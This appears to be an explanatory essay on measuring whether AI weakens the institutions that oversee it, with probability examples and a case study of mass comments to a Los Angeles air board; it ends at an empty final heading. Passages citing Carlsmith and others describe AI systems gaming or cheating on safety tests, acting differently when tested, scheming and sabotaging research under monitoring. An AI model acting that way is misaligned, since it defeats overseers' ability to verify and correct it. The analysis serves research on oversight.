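# Measuring whether AI is weakening the institutions that oversee it

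## What oversight capacity is and why some expect AI to reduce it

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means understanding what AI systems and the organisations that build and use them do, and exercising informed control over it. Three groups do much of this work. Regulators are government agencies that write and enforce rules. Safety staff work inside AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models without belonging to the company that made them.

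The institutions that oversee AI all have a limited supply of experts, hours and tools. Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe argue that progress in AI reduces that supply while also making the technical work of safety harder, so oversight and technical safety tend to fail together. If they are right, anyone who treats the two failures as unrelated will underestimate the chance of both happening. The argument is mostly about the future, but parts of it can be measured now, such as how many filings an agency reads, how much AI-written code an engineer checks, and how often a model cheats on a test.

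### Capacity, achievement, demand and the gap

The vocabulary comes from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI about AI developers that hand their own research over to AI. The paper defines an actor's oversight of a process as the extent to which the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants, for instance by reviewing AI-written work for errors. Oversight therefore requires both understanding and control. A manager who approves every change without following any of them lacks oversight, as does an academic who understands a model very well but has no say over its release.

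Oversight capacity is the ability to carry out oversight, given the expertise, staff, time and monitoring tools available. Oversight achieved is how much oversight people actually carry out, which can fall short of capacity because a company wants to save money or is negligent. Oversight demand is how much oversight the activity needs, and it grows with the volume of work, the rate of errors and the stakes of each decision. The oversight gap is demand minus oversight achieved. Chan and colleagues think the gap is what ultimately matters. Capacity matters because it limits how much oversight anyone can achieve.

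These definitions were written for research inside companies and have to be read somewhat more loosely to apply to a regulator. An agency does not run the process it oversees. It sees mostly what companies file, and it exercises control through permits, fines and orders. But the definitions require only an ability to check, an amount of checking done and an amount that ought to be done, and an agency has all three.

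Demand is the awkward quantity. How much checking a laboratory needs depends on how much risk one will accept in exchange for speed and lower cost, and people disagree about that, so Chan and colleagues look at changes in demand and leave its absolute level alone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, run into the same trouble with a close relative of the oversight gap. Their "capability–control gap" is

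G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, G grows. But neither term has an agreed scale, as Sienicki and Sienicki concede, and a growing G would not by itself show that control is inadequate. Safeguards may have had a comfortable margin to begin with, and a gap that never moves may have been unsafe all along.

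The two gaps also differ because Sienicki and Sienicki subtract what overseers could do, while Chan and colleagues subtract what overseers actually do. A developer that employs an excellent safety team but ignores it can therefore have a small capability–control gap and a large oversight gap.

### A worked example

An office that can check 100 files a week can check every file if it receives 80. If filings rise to 300 a week, it can check only a third of them, although its capacity has not changed. Its capacity does fall if its staff start to catch only 70% of the errors in the files they check, down from 90%.

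To see what each change does, suppose also that one file in ten contains an error and that staff pick files at random. The last row adds an AI tool that reads every file but catches only 70% of errors.

| Situation | Files received | Files checked | Errors present | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 80 | 8 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| More filings | 300 | 100 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
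| More filings, weaker checking | 300 | 100 | 30 | 7 | 23 |
| More filings, AI tool reads all | 300 | 300 | 30 | 21 | 9 |

The rise in filings accounts for almost all of the missed errors, so the climb in the weekly total from about one to 21 does not mean that the office became worse at its job. The loss of skill, the only real fall in capacity in the table, adds just two missed errors and would be easy to overlook. With the tool, each check is worse than it was at the start, but the office catches 21 errors a week, compared with 9 for its unaided staff at their best. Capacity can therefore rise while human skill falls, at least for as long as the tool works.

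Oversight achieved can also drop without any loss of capacity. If the director tells staff to approve anything from large, familiar companies without checking it, the office uses less of the capacity it has.

### How AI could reduce oversight capacity or outrun it

The most obvious way AI could strain oversight is by giving people more to review. AI systems produce text, code and experiments faster than people do, and each item may need a reader. This raises demand for oversight without changing capacity, as in the second row of the table. It reduces capacity only when reviewers spend time sorting items that they would otherwise spend checking them.

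Losing skills can directly reduce oversight capacity. Chan and colleagues expect that researchers who no longer write code or run experiments could lose the firsthand knowledge of their systems that they need to spot mistakes. AI-written results may also be harder to follow, for example because they use unfamiliar mathematics, so even reviewers who have kept their skills may catch fewer mistakes.

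Staff numbers could fall too. A company that can automate research has a reason to employ fewer researchers, which would leave fewer people to notice that something was wrong. At the extreme, Chan and colleagues worry that a handful of people could decide whether to build dangerous capabilities, with few internal or external checks.

Safety tests are one of the tools that make up oversight capacity, and they lose value if the model under test can game them, either by cheating on the task or by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats this as one of the main ways in which AI differs from other engineering, because a sufficiently sophisticated AI system might try to look safer than it is, which planes and nuclear plants never do. Whether real systems would do so was an open question when he wrote.

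Tests can mislead even without deceit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a developer that uses AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks with tools) for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The developer wants an overall estimate of how likely its next model is to be scheming (secretly working against its makers). Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much weight to give the results. AI agents can produce far more of these results than people can. But the agents share training data, training processes and often weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so they may make the same mistakes, and the volume of research makes those shared mistakes hard to notice.

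Suppose three studies each have a one-in-five chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they share a blind spot because they relied on the same AI model, that chance stays near 20%, so their agreement adds little reassurance.

Faster research makes several of these problems worse. Reviewers have less time to understand each decision, and each decision may matter more because the next model is a bigger step. Governments already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it. Chan and colleagues see no guarantee that governments will speed up along with the research, and they add that rushing can cause its own problems, such as restrictions that are too broad to be useful or impossible to enforce.

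### How AI could strengthen oversight

Chan and colleagues take just as seriously the possibility that AI will strengthen oversight. AI tools can review work automatically, perhaps better than people or at least more cheaply. If AI takes over routine coding, researchers could use the time they save for oversight, though Chan and colleagues note that the company may prefer to use it for building more capable models. AI agents leave detailed logs and intermediate reasoning that human colleagues don't, and a company can monitor an agent continuously in a way that no employee would tolerate. More capable systems may also make fewer errors, which would reduce the demand for oversight. Rapid progress can hurt oversight, but it could also push politicians to take notice.

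They offer an analogy from programming. Modern languages let people write far more complex software than they could in assembly code, low-level instructions close to what a processor executes, and the programs still do roughly what their programmers intended. Programmers no longer see the machine instructions but have more control over the result, and hardly anyone regards this as a failure of oversight.

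The strength of the analogy depends on how far people can trust the intermediate layer. Compilers, the programs that translate such languages into machine instructions, rarely make mistakes. An AI reviewer has no comparable track record, and if it shares a blind spot with the AI system whose work it reviews, it will miss the errors that most need catching. Similarly, a complete log of what a thousand agents did overnight is a great help to overseers only if they have a reliable way to read it.

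Nothing in these mechanisms settles which direction wins. Chan and colleagues leave the net effect open and propose metrics for finding out.

### The technical premise and the institutional premise

Arguments for an AI catastrophe typically rest on two premises. The technical premise is that making advanced AI safe is too hard to do in time. The institutional premise is that companies and governments will fail to respond adequately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, asserted both in 2022, in a sentence that Lawfare quotes in an article on his more recent book. He expected humanity to fail at alignment and to make no serious attempt at it.

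Carlsmith explains why the technical premise is not enough on its own. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would stop flying rather than crash constantly. So a pessimist has to explain why anyone would release an AI system that is liable to seek power against its makers' wishes. Carlsmith answers that such a system may be very useful and behave well in every test, that competitors will press each other to take risks, and that a careless developer becomes more likely as more companies and states become able to build such systems. He does not think this is inevitable. Drug companies also compete, and regulation and liability have mostly kept that competition from ruining safety.

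Pessimists disagree about how much their case depends on each premise. In *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, Rob Bensinger says that his pessimism requires only weak claims about society, for example that if fifty large AI companies could use a dangerous system, at least one would. The philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz had objected that the pessimists' case was "almost more about sociology" than about computer science, and therefore looked overconfident. Stefan Schubert similarly argued that if the outcome depends on how society responds, which nobody knows, then nobody should be very confident of doom. Bensinger acknowledges the tension and calls uncertainty about society one of his largest sources of hope. But he thinks the required response is so far outside anything civilisation has done that he can expect failure without predicting how it will happen.

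He remarks that a response is adequate or inadequate only relative to what the problem requires. A harder technical problem therefore makes institutional failure more likely even if AI leaves every institution as strong as it was, because demand on the institutions rises while their capacity stays the same. The claim that AI also reduces capacity needs its own evidence.

### Who argues that AI worsens both

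Carlsmith argues that a system that is better at deceiving people than people are at detecting deception makes alignment harder to verify and corrupts the information on which companies and governments act. He expects early, clumsy misbehaviour to serve as a warning, but he expects such warnings to become rarer as systems get better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, whether or not anyone has fixed the underlying problem. Officials would then see fewer incidents and might relax. He adds that a power-seeking system could also weaken institutions directly by sowing confusion and mistrust.

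But he also says that the institutions facing such systems would have better means of detection, including some built with AI, than institutions had in 2021, and that a frightening accident could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a different argument, which does not depend on AI being deceptive, in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments and economies have served human interests partly because they could not run without human labour and thought. As AI outcompetes people in one function after another, that dependence weakens, and so does people's influence. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of the paper, one co-author says that gradual disempowerment is interesting largely because it raises the risk of an AI takeover, much as races between developers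 do. The co-author acknowledges that the paper does not spell out this connection. A reader in the same discussion doubted that people would lose influence in this way, because owners and politicians would still see what their AI systems were doing and could change course.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) comes closest to describing a fall in oversight capacity. In what Sahoo calls a "capacity cascade", institutions move from one visible crisis to the next, lose the analysts who could think further ahead, delegate more to AI, and end up without the expertise to contest its decisions. In his simulation, human capacity declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures deserve little weight because they come from equations he chose to describe a hypothetical world after human-level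 AI arrives, not from data on real institutions.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including Kulveit's, notes that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. For example, an agency that relies on AI to sort its mail can, for now, go back to hiring people to read it.

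*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by a self-described newcomer to the field, accepts that AI will erode institutions but argues that they were already unhealthy. It cites, among other evidence, a rise in the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy, from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Adult literacy is a poor proxy for the competence of regulators, which the essay does not measure. Still, it is plausible that institutions were already weak, and this makes it harder to attribute poor oversight to AI. An agency that was already short of staff has more reason to adopt AI tools, so heavy use of AI and poor oversight could appear together even where the tools did no damage.

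## What would count as evidence that AI is the cause

Counting AI tools is not enough to determine whether AI caused a loss of oversight. Determining this is worth the effort only if the link between technical and institutional failure meaningfully changes the risk.

### How much the correlation changes the risk

Suppose someone gives the technical premise (safety is too hard to achieve in time) a probability of 40%, and the institutional premise (companies and governments respond inadequately) a probability of 50%. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. But if institutions are 80% likely to respond inadequately when the technical premise is true, the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%.

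The probability of each event on its own is the same in both cases. Institutional failure is still 50% likely overall because it is only 30% likely when the technical problem is manageable.

| Outcome | Independent premises | Correlated premises |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 20% | 32% |
| Only the technical premise true | 20% | 8% |
| Only the institutional premise true | 30% | 18% |
| Neither premise true | 30% | 42% |

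If there is a 40% chance that the technical problem is too hard and a 50% chance that institutions fail, the chance of both can be anywhere from zero to 40%. It is 40% if institutions fail in every case where the problem is too hard, and zero if they fail in none of those cases. Someone who multiplies the two numbers to get 20% is assuming that the two events are independent, often without noticing.

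The effect of correlated failures grows with the number of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

A related calculation in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) bears more directly on institutions. The paper lists four ways humanity might survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI systems have harmless goals, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each has a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%.

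Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of that paper, argues that the last 50% is too generous. Oversight of powerful AI would probably rely on AI, and an AI overseer is trustworthy only if alignment has succeeded. If half of the possible oversight methods rely on AI, and so are useless once alignment has failed, the chance that oversight works falls to 25% and the overall risk rises to about 9.4%. Grossi then adds a ban on research as a crude form of oversight, which is also unavailable once the ban has failed. If AI-based oversight, a ban and other methods each make up a third of the possibilities, the risk is about 10.4%.

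This correction applies only to someone whose 50% ignored the earlier failures. Cappelen and colleagues ask for the chance that each layer works on the supposition that the previous layers have failed, and anyone who really answered that question has already allowed for the overlap. The even splits also rest on a rule for assigning probabilities under ignorance that Grossi admits is controversial. Still, the mistake is an easy one to make. The exact formula for two premises is

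P(T and I) = P(T) × P(I | T),

where T is the technical premise, I is the institutional premise and P(I | T) is the probability of I if T is true. People tend to estimate how likely institutions are to fail in general and put that number in the place of P(I | T). In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith mentions another reason why such products may come out too low. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final number.

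Correlation between the two failures raises the risk of catastrophe only if one working safeguard is enough to prevent it. If catastrophe requires both failures, the correlation in the table raises the risk from 20% to 32%. If either failure alone would bring catastrophe, the same correlation lowers the risk from 70% to 58%. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports a discussion in which participants thought that Carlsmith's model leaned too far towards the optimistic view that one success is enough to prevent catastrophe. They called for a balance between that view and the view that one failure is enough to cause it.

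Neither view fits every case. A government that kept unsafe systems off the market would protect people even if nobody had solved alignment. But a technical solution only helps if companies use it, so technical success depends on at least some institutional success. The argument that correlation makes things worse is therefore strongest where institutions could compensate for a technical failure.

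### Four ways the premises could be related

A correlation between the premises could have several causes, and AI is only one of them.

As AI systems become more capable, they could become harder to make safe, while the people who oversee them could fall behind or lose their skills. To see how this produces a correlation between the two problems, suppose that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that the problems are independent at either pace.

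| Pace of AI progress | Technical premise | Institutional premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Slow | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average of the two | 40% | 50% | 32% |

The averages match the example above, but the probability of institutional failure has to jump from 10% to 90% with the pace of progress, which is an enormous effect. If fast progress raises it only from 40% to 60%, and raises the probability of the technical premise from 30% to 50%, the joint probability is 21%, hardly more than the 20% under independence. When fast and slow progress are equally likely, the increase over independence is the difference in the technical premise's probability times the difference in the institutional premise's probability, divided by four, so it stays small if the pace has little effect on either premise.

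The correlation also depends on uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. Someone who was sure that progress would be fast would put the premises at 70% and 90% and multiply them to get 63%, with no correlation to correct for. Proof that AI harms institutions might therefore only justify putting the institutional premise above 50%. Establishing a correlation also requires evidence that the same progress makes the technical premise more likely, which figures on staffing or code review cannot provide.

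Commercial competition could worsen both technical and institutional failures, even if AI tools did no harm to anyone's ability to oversee. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, usually some performance. They compare seven alignment techniques and find that the low-tax techniques closest to current practice, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, tend to fail under the same conditions. Two techniques that avoid most of those conditions have a high safety tax, which private developers are unlikely to accept for fear of falling behind. The comparison, which Dung and Mai describe as exploratory, rests on argument rather than experiments. But the mechanism is plausible, and the same fear gives a company a reason to cut back on review. If competition is the cause, the remedy would be different too. Dung and Mai suggest publicly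 funded projects, which do not face the same pressure.

Weak institutions could also make the technical premise more likely to be true. AI is less likely to be made safe in time if a government cannot slow a reckless developer, or if a company gives its safety researchers too few people or computers. In that case, the correlation would be real, but AI would not have caused the institutions' weakness, which may have existed long before AI arrived.

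A determined institutional response might also make the technical problem worse. Grossi describes a hypothetical accident that frightens governments into trying to ban AI research. Research loses its funding, but powerful AI arrives anyway, more slowly and largely by improving itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date. He compares this with nuclear power, where the halt in research after Chornobyl and other accidents arguably left the world with older, less safe reactors. If such cases were common, they would weaken or even reverse the correlation.

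Finally, there may be no link. Agencies can decline because of budget cuts, political conflict or low pay, all of which existed before modern AI. Both premises could still be true, but the probability of both would simply be the product of their separate probabilities. This possibility is hard to rule out from trends alone, because AI use has risen steeply in recent years and will correlate with anything else that has moved steadily over the same period.

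| Relationship | Does it link the premises? | What measurements should find |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress worsens both | Yes, while the pace is uncertain | Oversight worsens most where AI exposure is greatest, even among organisations under equal competitive pressure |
| Competition worsens both | Yes | Oversight is weakest where competition is fiercest, whether or not AI use is heavy |
| Weak institutions make AI safety harder | Yes | Oversight weakens first and safety research suffers later |
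| No link | No | Oversight worsens equally with and without AI exposure |

Real cases may combine several rows. Competition could push a company to hand its programming to AI, and its engineers could then forget how to check code. AI would be a cause of that lost skill even though competition led the company to use it. But if the companies under the most pressure are always the heaviest users of AI, comparing companies can't show how much AI and competition each contributed.

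### How far an observation should move belief

The strength of an observation as evidence for a hypothesis depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. An observation can fit a hypothesis perfectly and still be poor evidence for it, because it may be about as probable if the hypothesis is false. Suppose someone initially gives a 30% probability to the hypothesis that AI is reducing the capacity of the institutions that oversee it.

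That person then learns that agencies use more AI every year. This is quite likely if the hypothesis is true, say 0.8. But it is also fairly likely if the hypothesis is false, say 0.6, because agencies would buy useful tools whether or not the tools did damage. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3. By Bayes' rule the new probability is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66,

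which is about 36%.

Now suppose the person learns something more specific, that agencies got worse at catching errors mainly where AI use was heavy. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of finding this might be only 0.5, since the effect could be too small or too recent to detect. If the hypothesis is false, the chance might be 0.1. The ratio is 5, so the person's belief in the hypothesis rises from 30% to about 68%.

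| Observation | Probability if true | Probability if false | Belief if observed | Belief if not observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies use more AI every year | 0.8 | 0.6 | 36% | 18% |
| Checking worsens mainly where AI use is heavy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68% | 19% |

All of these inputs are invented, and people could reasonably choose others. Rising AI use, the first observation, is more likely than the second if the hypothesis is true, but it is much weaker evidence because it would probably have turned up even if the hypothesis were false. The last column shows that a lack of rising AI use would still count against the hypothesis about as much as the absence of the second, more specific finding, because AI tools cannot erode the skills of people who do not use them.

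Evidence changes the overall risk less than it changes belief in the hypothesis. Suppose the probability that both premises hold is 32% if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false. With a 30% belief in the hypothesis, the overall probability that both hold is about 23.6%. Learning that agencies use more AI raises it to 24.4%, and learning that checking has worsened mainly where AI use is heavy raises it to 28.2%. These increases are probably too small, because evidence that AI damages institutions would also be a reason to raise the 50% estimate for institutional failure.

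### Five tests for an indicator

The difficulty with most candidate evidence is the second of the two probabilities, the chance of seeing it even if AI is not the cause. Four common weaknesses keep that chance high: the indicator tracks only AI use, comes from a single date, has nothing to compare it with, or has an obvious alternative explanation. A fifth weakness matters for the correlation specifically, which is that the same number may stand for both premises. An indicator would be strong evidence if it passed these tests:

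1. It measures oversight capacity or the oversight gap (how far oversight falls short of what is needed), and not merely the use of AI.
2. It changes over time.
3. It changes more where exposure to AI is greater.
4. The data make it possible to exclude rival causes.
5. It does not draw on the same data as the measure of technical difficulty.

Much of the available data doesn't show whether oversight has weakened. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and sort them by what they track. Two of them, the share of research spending that goes to computing and the way a company divides its computing power between activities, track only how far automation has gone. Both could show automation increasing while the company's oversight improved.

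Other metrics on the list come closer. In one experiment, a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a test environment and count how often its monitoring caught the attempts. This would measure the company's capacity to catch sabotage, but not whether AI systems would try it unprompted. Another metric is the share of AI-written work that has defects, grouped by how carefully people reviewed it. Chan and colleagues regard this as a direct measure of the oversight gap, but it depends on someone finding the defects, and existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones.

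AI developers have begun to publish some of their own figures. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on staff productivity, the role of AI in development, its ability to oversee AI agents and intervene in what they do, and the resources used. OpenAI's figures include the speed of experiments, the success rate of its agents and how often people had to step in. None of these figures covers whether staff understand the work, which is half of what oversight requires. Neither company has said what value of any metric would make it limit automation.

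A single measurement cannot show a decline. If engineers at a company review 60% of its AI-written code, that share may be falling from 90% or rising from 30%. Measurements also need to start before AI came into wide use, because a decline that began earlier must have had some other cause, at least at first.

The method of measurement also has to stay the same throughout. A company that builds better monitoring will catch more AI systems trying to subvert its research, so the count can rise even if the systems' behaviour hasn't changed. Survey answers can also drift while the tools stay the same, because, as Chan and colleagues note, people may overrate AI tools when they are new and underrate them once they are used to them.

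Comparing institutions with heavy and light exposure to AI is the best way to separate its effects from those of other changes in the same years. Suppose a regulator tests its offices by planting known errors in filings. The share of planted errors caught falls from 90% to 78% in offices that use AI heavily, and from 90% to 86% in offices that hardly use it. The four-point fall common to both groups probably has some other cause, such as a new and more complicated form. AI might explain the remaining eight points of the fall in the offices that use it heavily.

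Those eight points can be attributed to AI only if both groups would have changed equally without it, which is often doubtful. An office with a growing backlog has more reason to adopt AI, and its accuracy might have fallen further anyway. It can also be hard to find an office with no exposure to AI. One that uses no AI tools may still receive thousands of AI-written filings, so an analyst would have to measure exposure by the filings an office receives as well as the tools its staff use. The problem is worse among leading AI developers, because there are only a few and all of them use AI heavily.

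The number of research staff could grow during the years when automation advances fastest, then shrink. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each worker more productive while some tasks still need people. Someone who looked only at the years of growth would conclude that automation does not threaten staff numbers.

Other causes are easiest to overlook when AI is a plausible explanation. Chan and colleagues warn that the number of researchers at a company can change with funding, the labour market or strategy, and that researchers may spend their time differently because management has new priorities. A hiring freeze or a new government can also affect a regulator's work. Fast-growing companies have many newcomers, who might review code poorly because they don't yet know the system.

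The best way to rule out such causes is to assign AI use at random. If a company randomly chose half of its reviewers to work with an AI assistant for six months, then tested all its reviewers without it, budgets and management could not explain a difference between the groups. If random assignment is not possible, researchers can make a weaker version of the same comparison when a tool reaches different offices on different dates, provided the dates do not depend on how well each office was doing.

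The last test is the easiest to fail by accident. Chan and colleagues count tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or cheating, as measures of oversight demand, because a model that behaves badly needs more watching. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the same results are also natural evidence for the technical premise that alignment is hard. Anyone who uses a rise in cheating as evidence both for that premise and for failing oversight will find that the two move together perfectly, because both come from the same measurement.

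The oversight gap passes the first test but has a subtler version of the same problem. Suppose that technical difficulty and the amount of oversight people carry out are unrelated and vary by the same amount. If demand for oversight equals technical difficulty, the gap is difficulty minus the oversight carried out. The correlation between difficulty and the gap is then 1/√2, or about 0.71 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, entirely because difficulty is used to calculate the gap. A gap can be evidence of a real link only if it is split into its parts and at least the oversight side is measured on its own.

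### Whether rising demand counts as institutional failure

People disagree about whether an office has failed if it misses more errors only because it receives more files.

It can be argued that AI causes institutional failure even if all it does is produce more for people to check. Oversight is meant to protect the public, and inspectors' skills don't make the public safer if most filings go unread. Chan and colleagues' emphasis on the gap fits this view, as does Bensinger's point about adequacy. Keeping the same staff can also be a choice. An agency that does so through one sudden surge in filings is unlucky, but if filings grow for five years and the government never gives it more staff, the government has failed to respond.

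The case against calling an institution weaker when its problem outgrows it is that the institution itself has not declined. Counting such cases would make the claim that AI weakens institutions true almost by definition, since every harder problem would then produce a weaker institution. It would also group together problems that need different remedies. An office that has lost skill needs training or a period of work without AI, while an office swamped with filings may need more staff, better sorting tools or a limit on submissions.

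A sceptic who thinks that AI does not affect institutions can still accept the whole correlation between the technical premise and institutional failure. Suppose that institutions have a fixed capacity and AI does not affect them. They respond adequately 70% of the time if the technical problem is manageable, but only 20% of the time if it is too hard, because a harder problem demands more of them. Institutional failure is then 80% likely if the technical premise is true and 30% likely if it is false. If the premise has a 40% chance of being true, the probability that it is true and institutions also fail is 32%, the same as in the correlated example.

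The wider meaning is right for estimating the risk of catastrophe, because an inadequate response is just as dangerous whatever caused it, but it makes a poor test of whether AI weakens institutions. A workable compromise is to separate demand for oversight that grows because there is more to check from demand that grows because AI systems are harder to make safe. An analyst can count filings or lines of code without taking a view on alignment, so a gap caused by volume can be used as evidence about institutions, as long as the analyst doesn't describe it as a loss of capacity. A gap caused by models behaving worse should be counted only once, as evidence about the technical problem.

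## AI-written comments in public consultations

Public consultations are an obvious place to check whether AI is adding to regulators' workload. Anyone can write to a government agency about a proposed rule, a chatbot can draft the letter in seconds, and agency staff have to deal with whatever arrives. The best-documented cases concern proposed rules on gas heaters, telecoms and student aid rather than AI, but they are relevant because a government that writes rules for AI will probably consult the public in much the same way.

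### What agencies owe to commenters

A US federal agency that wants to make a rule generally has to publish a proposal, accept written comments and then explain its final decision, a process called notice and comment. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* (2023), the agency has to identify and consider the significant issues that commenters raise, and give a reasoned explanation of how they influenced its decision. The process is not a vote, so one comment that exposes a mistake in the agency's cost estimates can matter more than 100,000 comments that merely object.

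Advocacy groups were running mass comment campaigns long before chatbots, with supporters sending federal agencies identical or nearly identical letters. Some agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, routinely group the copies and answer them together, so 50,000 copies of a letter need not take much longer to read than 50. The GW Regulatory Studies Center commentary, published weeks after ChatGPT's release, concluded that chatbots were unlikely to cause new problems. But it left open whether a chatbot could vary the letters enough to keep software from grouping them.

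The author also relied on technical limits at Regulations.gov, the main website for federal comments. People who use the web form must pass a test designed to keep out bots. Organisations that submit comments in bulk need a digital key, which allows at most 500 submissions an hour. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because an organisation can hold two keys and so could submit 20,000 comments in 20 hours. The better protection is probably that the government knows who holds each key and can revoke it.

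State and local bodies follow their own procedures and may be easier to flood with comments. In California, local bodies must let the public address them on any matter of interest, and speakers need not give their real names. Elected politicians also make many of the decisions, and the number of people who object may matter to them even if no letter raises a new issue.

### The South Coast vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules meant to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electricity. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have set targets for electric heat pumps to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance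 they sold. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 deaths. The board rejected them by seven votes to five.

The district received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, while most items on its agenda attract a handful. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) cites public records that connect these comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner in a lobbying firm, hired CiviClick. His firm's clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

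CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If each letter came from a different person in that group, about 4% responded. A genuine campaign might well get that response rate, so the volume alone is not a sign of fraud.

Staff at the district had better reasons to be suspicious. Takemura reports that several messages came from the same CiviClick email address but appeared to be from different people, though that could just be how the platform sends its users' letters. It is harder to explain why one message thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

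The district contacted 172 people whose names were on the letters, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three (60%) knew nothing about it. With so few replies, the 95% confidence interval for that share is roughly 15% to 95%.

Even that wide range assumes that the five people who replied were typical, which is doubtful. Someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has more reason to reply than someone who really sent a letter, but people who don't exist can't reply at all. Fewer than 2% of the letters in the sample were false if all 167 people who didn't reply had sent theirs, and nearly 99% were false if none had. The district called the result inconclusive, and Clevinger suggested that the three people who denied sending letters might have forgotten after nearly a year. Their denials are a good reason for a proper investigation, but they give almost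 no information about how many letters were fake.

AI's role is even less clear. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the first version of the newspaper's story, which acknowledged that nobody outside the campaign knew how it had used AI. After publication, Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times that AI had not written these letters. His company offers a tool that helps write such letters, and he said clients were now using it in other campaigns. He would not explain how the South Coast letters were produced, citing confidentiality agreements.

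Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of this denial. Clevinger does have an interest in making it, but neither Takemura nor the newspaper cites any direct evidence that AI wrote the letters. The letters are public records, so a researcher could at least check how many share the same wording. Thousands of copies of a few templates would point to a conventional form-letter campaign.

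People who retold the story tended to leave out the uncertainty. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2026 analysis of a California bill, described the letters as apparently AI-generated. It also quoted a coalition of local governments as claiming that "many" people in the district's check had been unaware of the letters, although the number was three.

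### Whether the letters changed the vote

Unnamed insiders at the district told the Los Angeles Times that the letters almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, who had a reason to make his campaign look effective, took the same view in a sponsored article in a trade magazine. The district's spokeswoman could not comment on whether the campaign had influenced the board.

Two members changing sides would have reversed the vote, so even a small effect could have mattered. But the board was under pressure from many directions. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. In the weeks before the vote, US Attorney Bill Essayli warned the board that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about cost. Janet Nguyen,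 a board member who voted against the rules, also cited cost.

With that much opposition, a narrow defeat would have been fairly likely even without the letters sent through CiviClick, so the result is weak evidence that they mattered. Knowing whether any board member changed position after the letters arrived would be more informative.

Even if the letters decided the vote, it would not follow that AI did. Twenty thousand real letters from a conventional campaign might have impressed the board just as much. Clevinger also described his company's outreach as gruelling work that needed careful planning, which does not sound like a job that AI had made easy. Blaming AI would require evidence that the campaign could not have produced as many letters, or such convincing ones, without it.

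### Later inquiries and a new law

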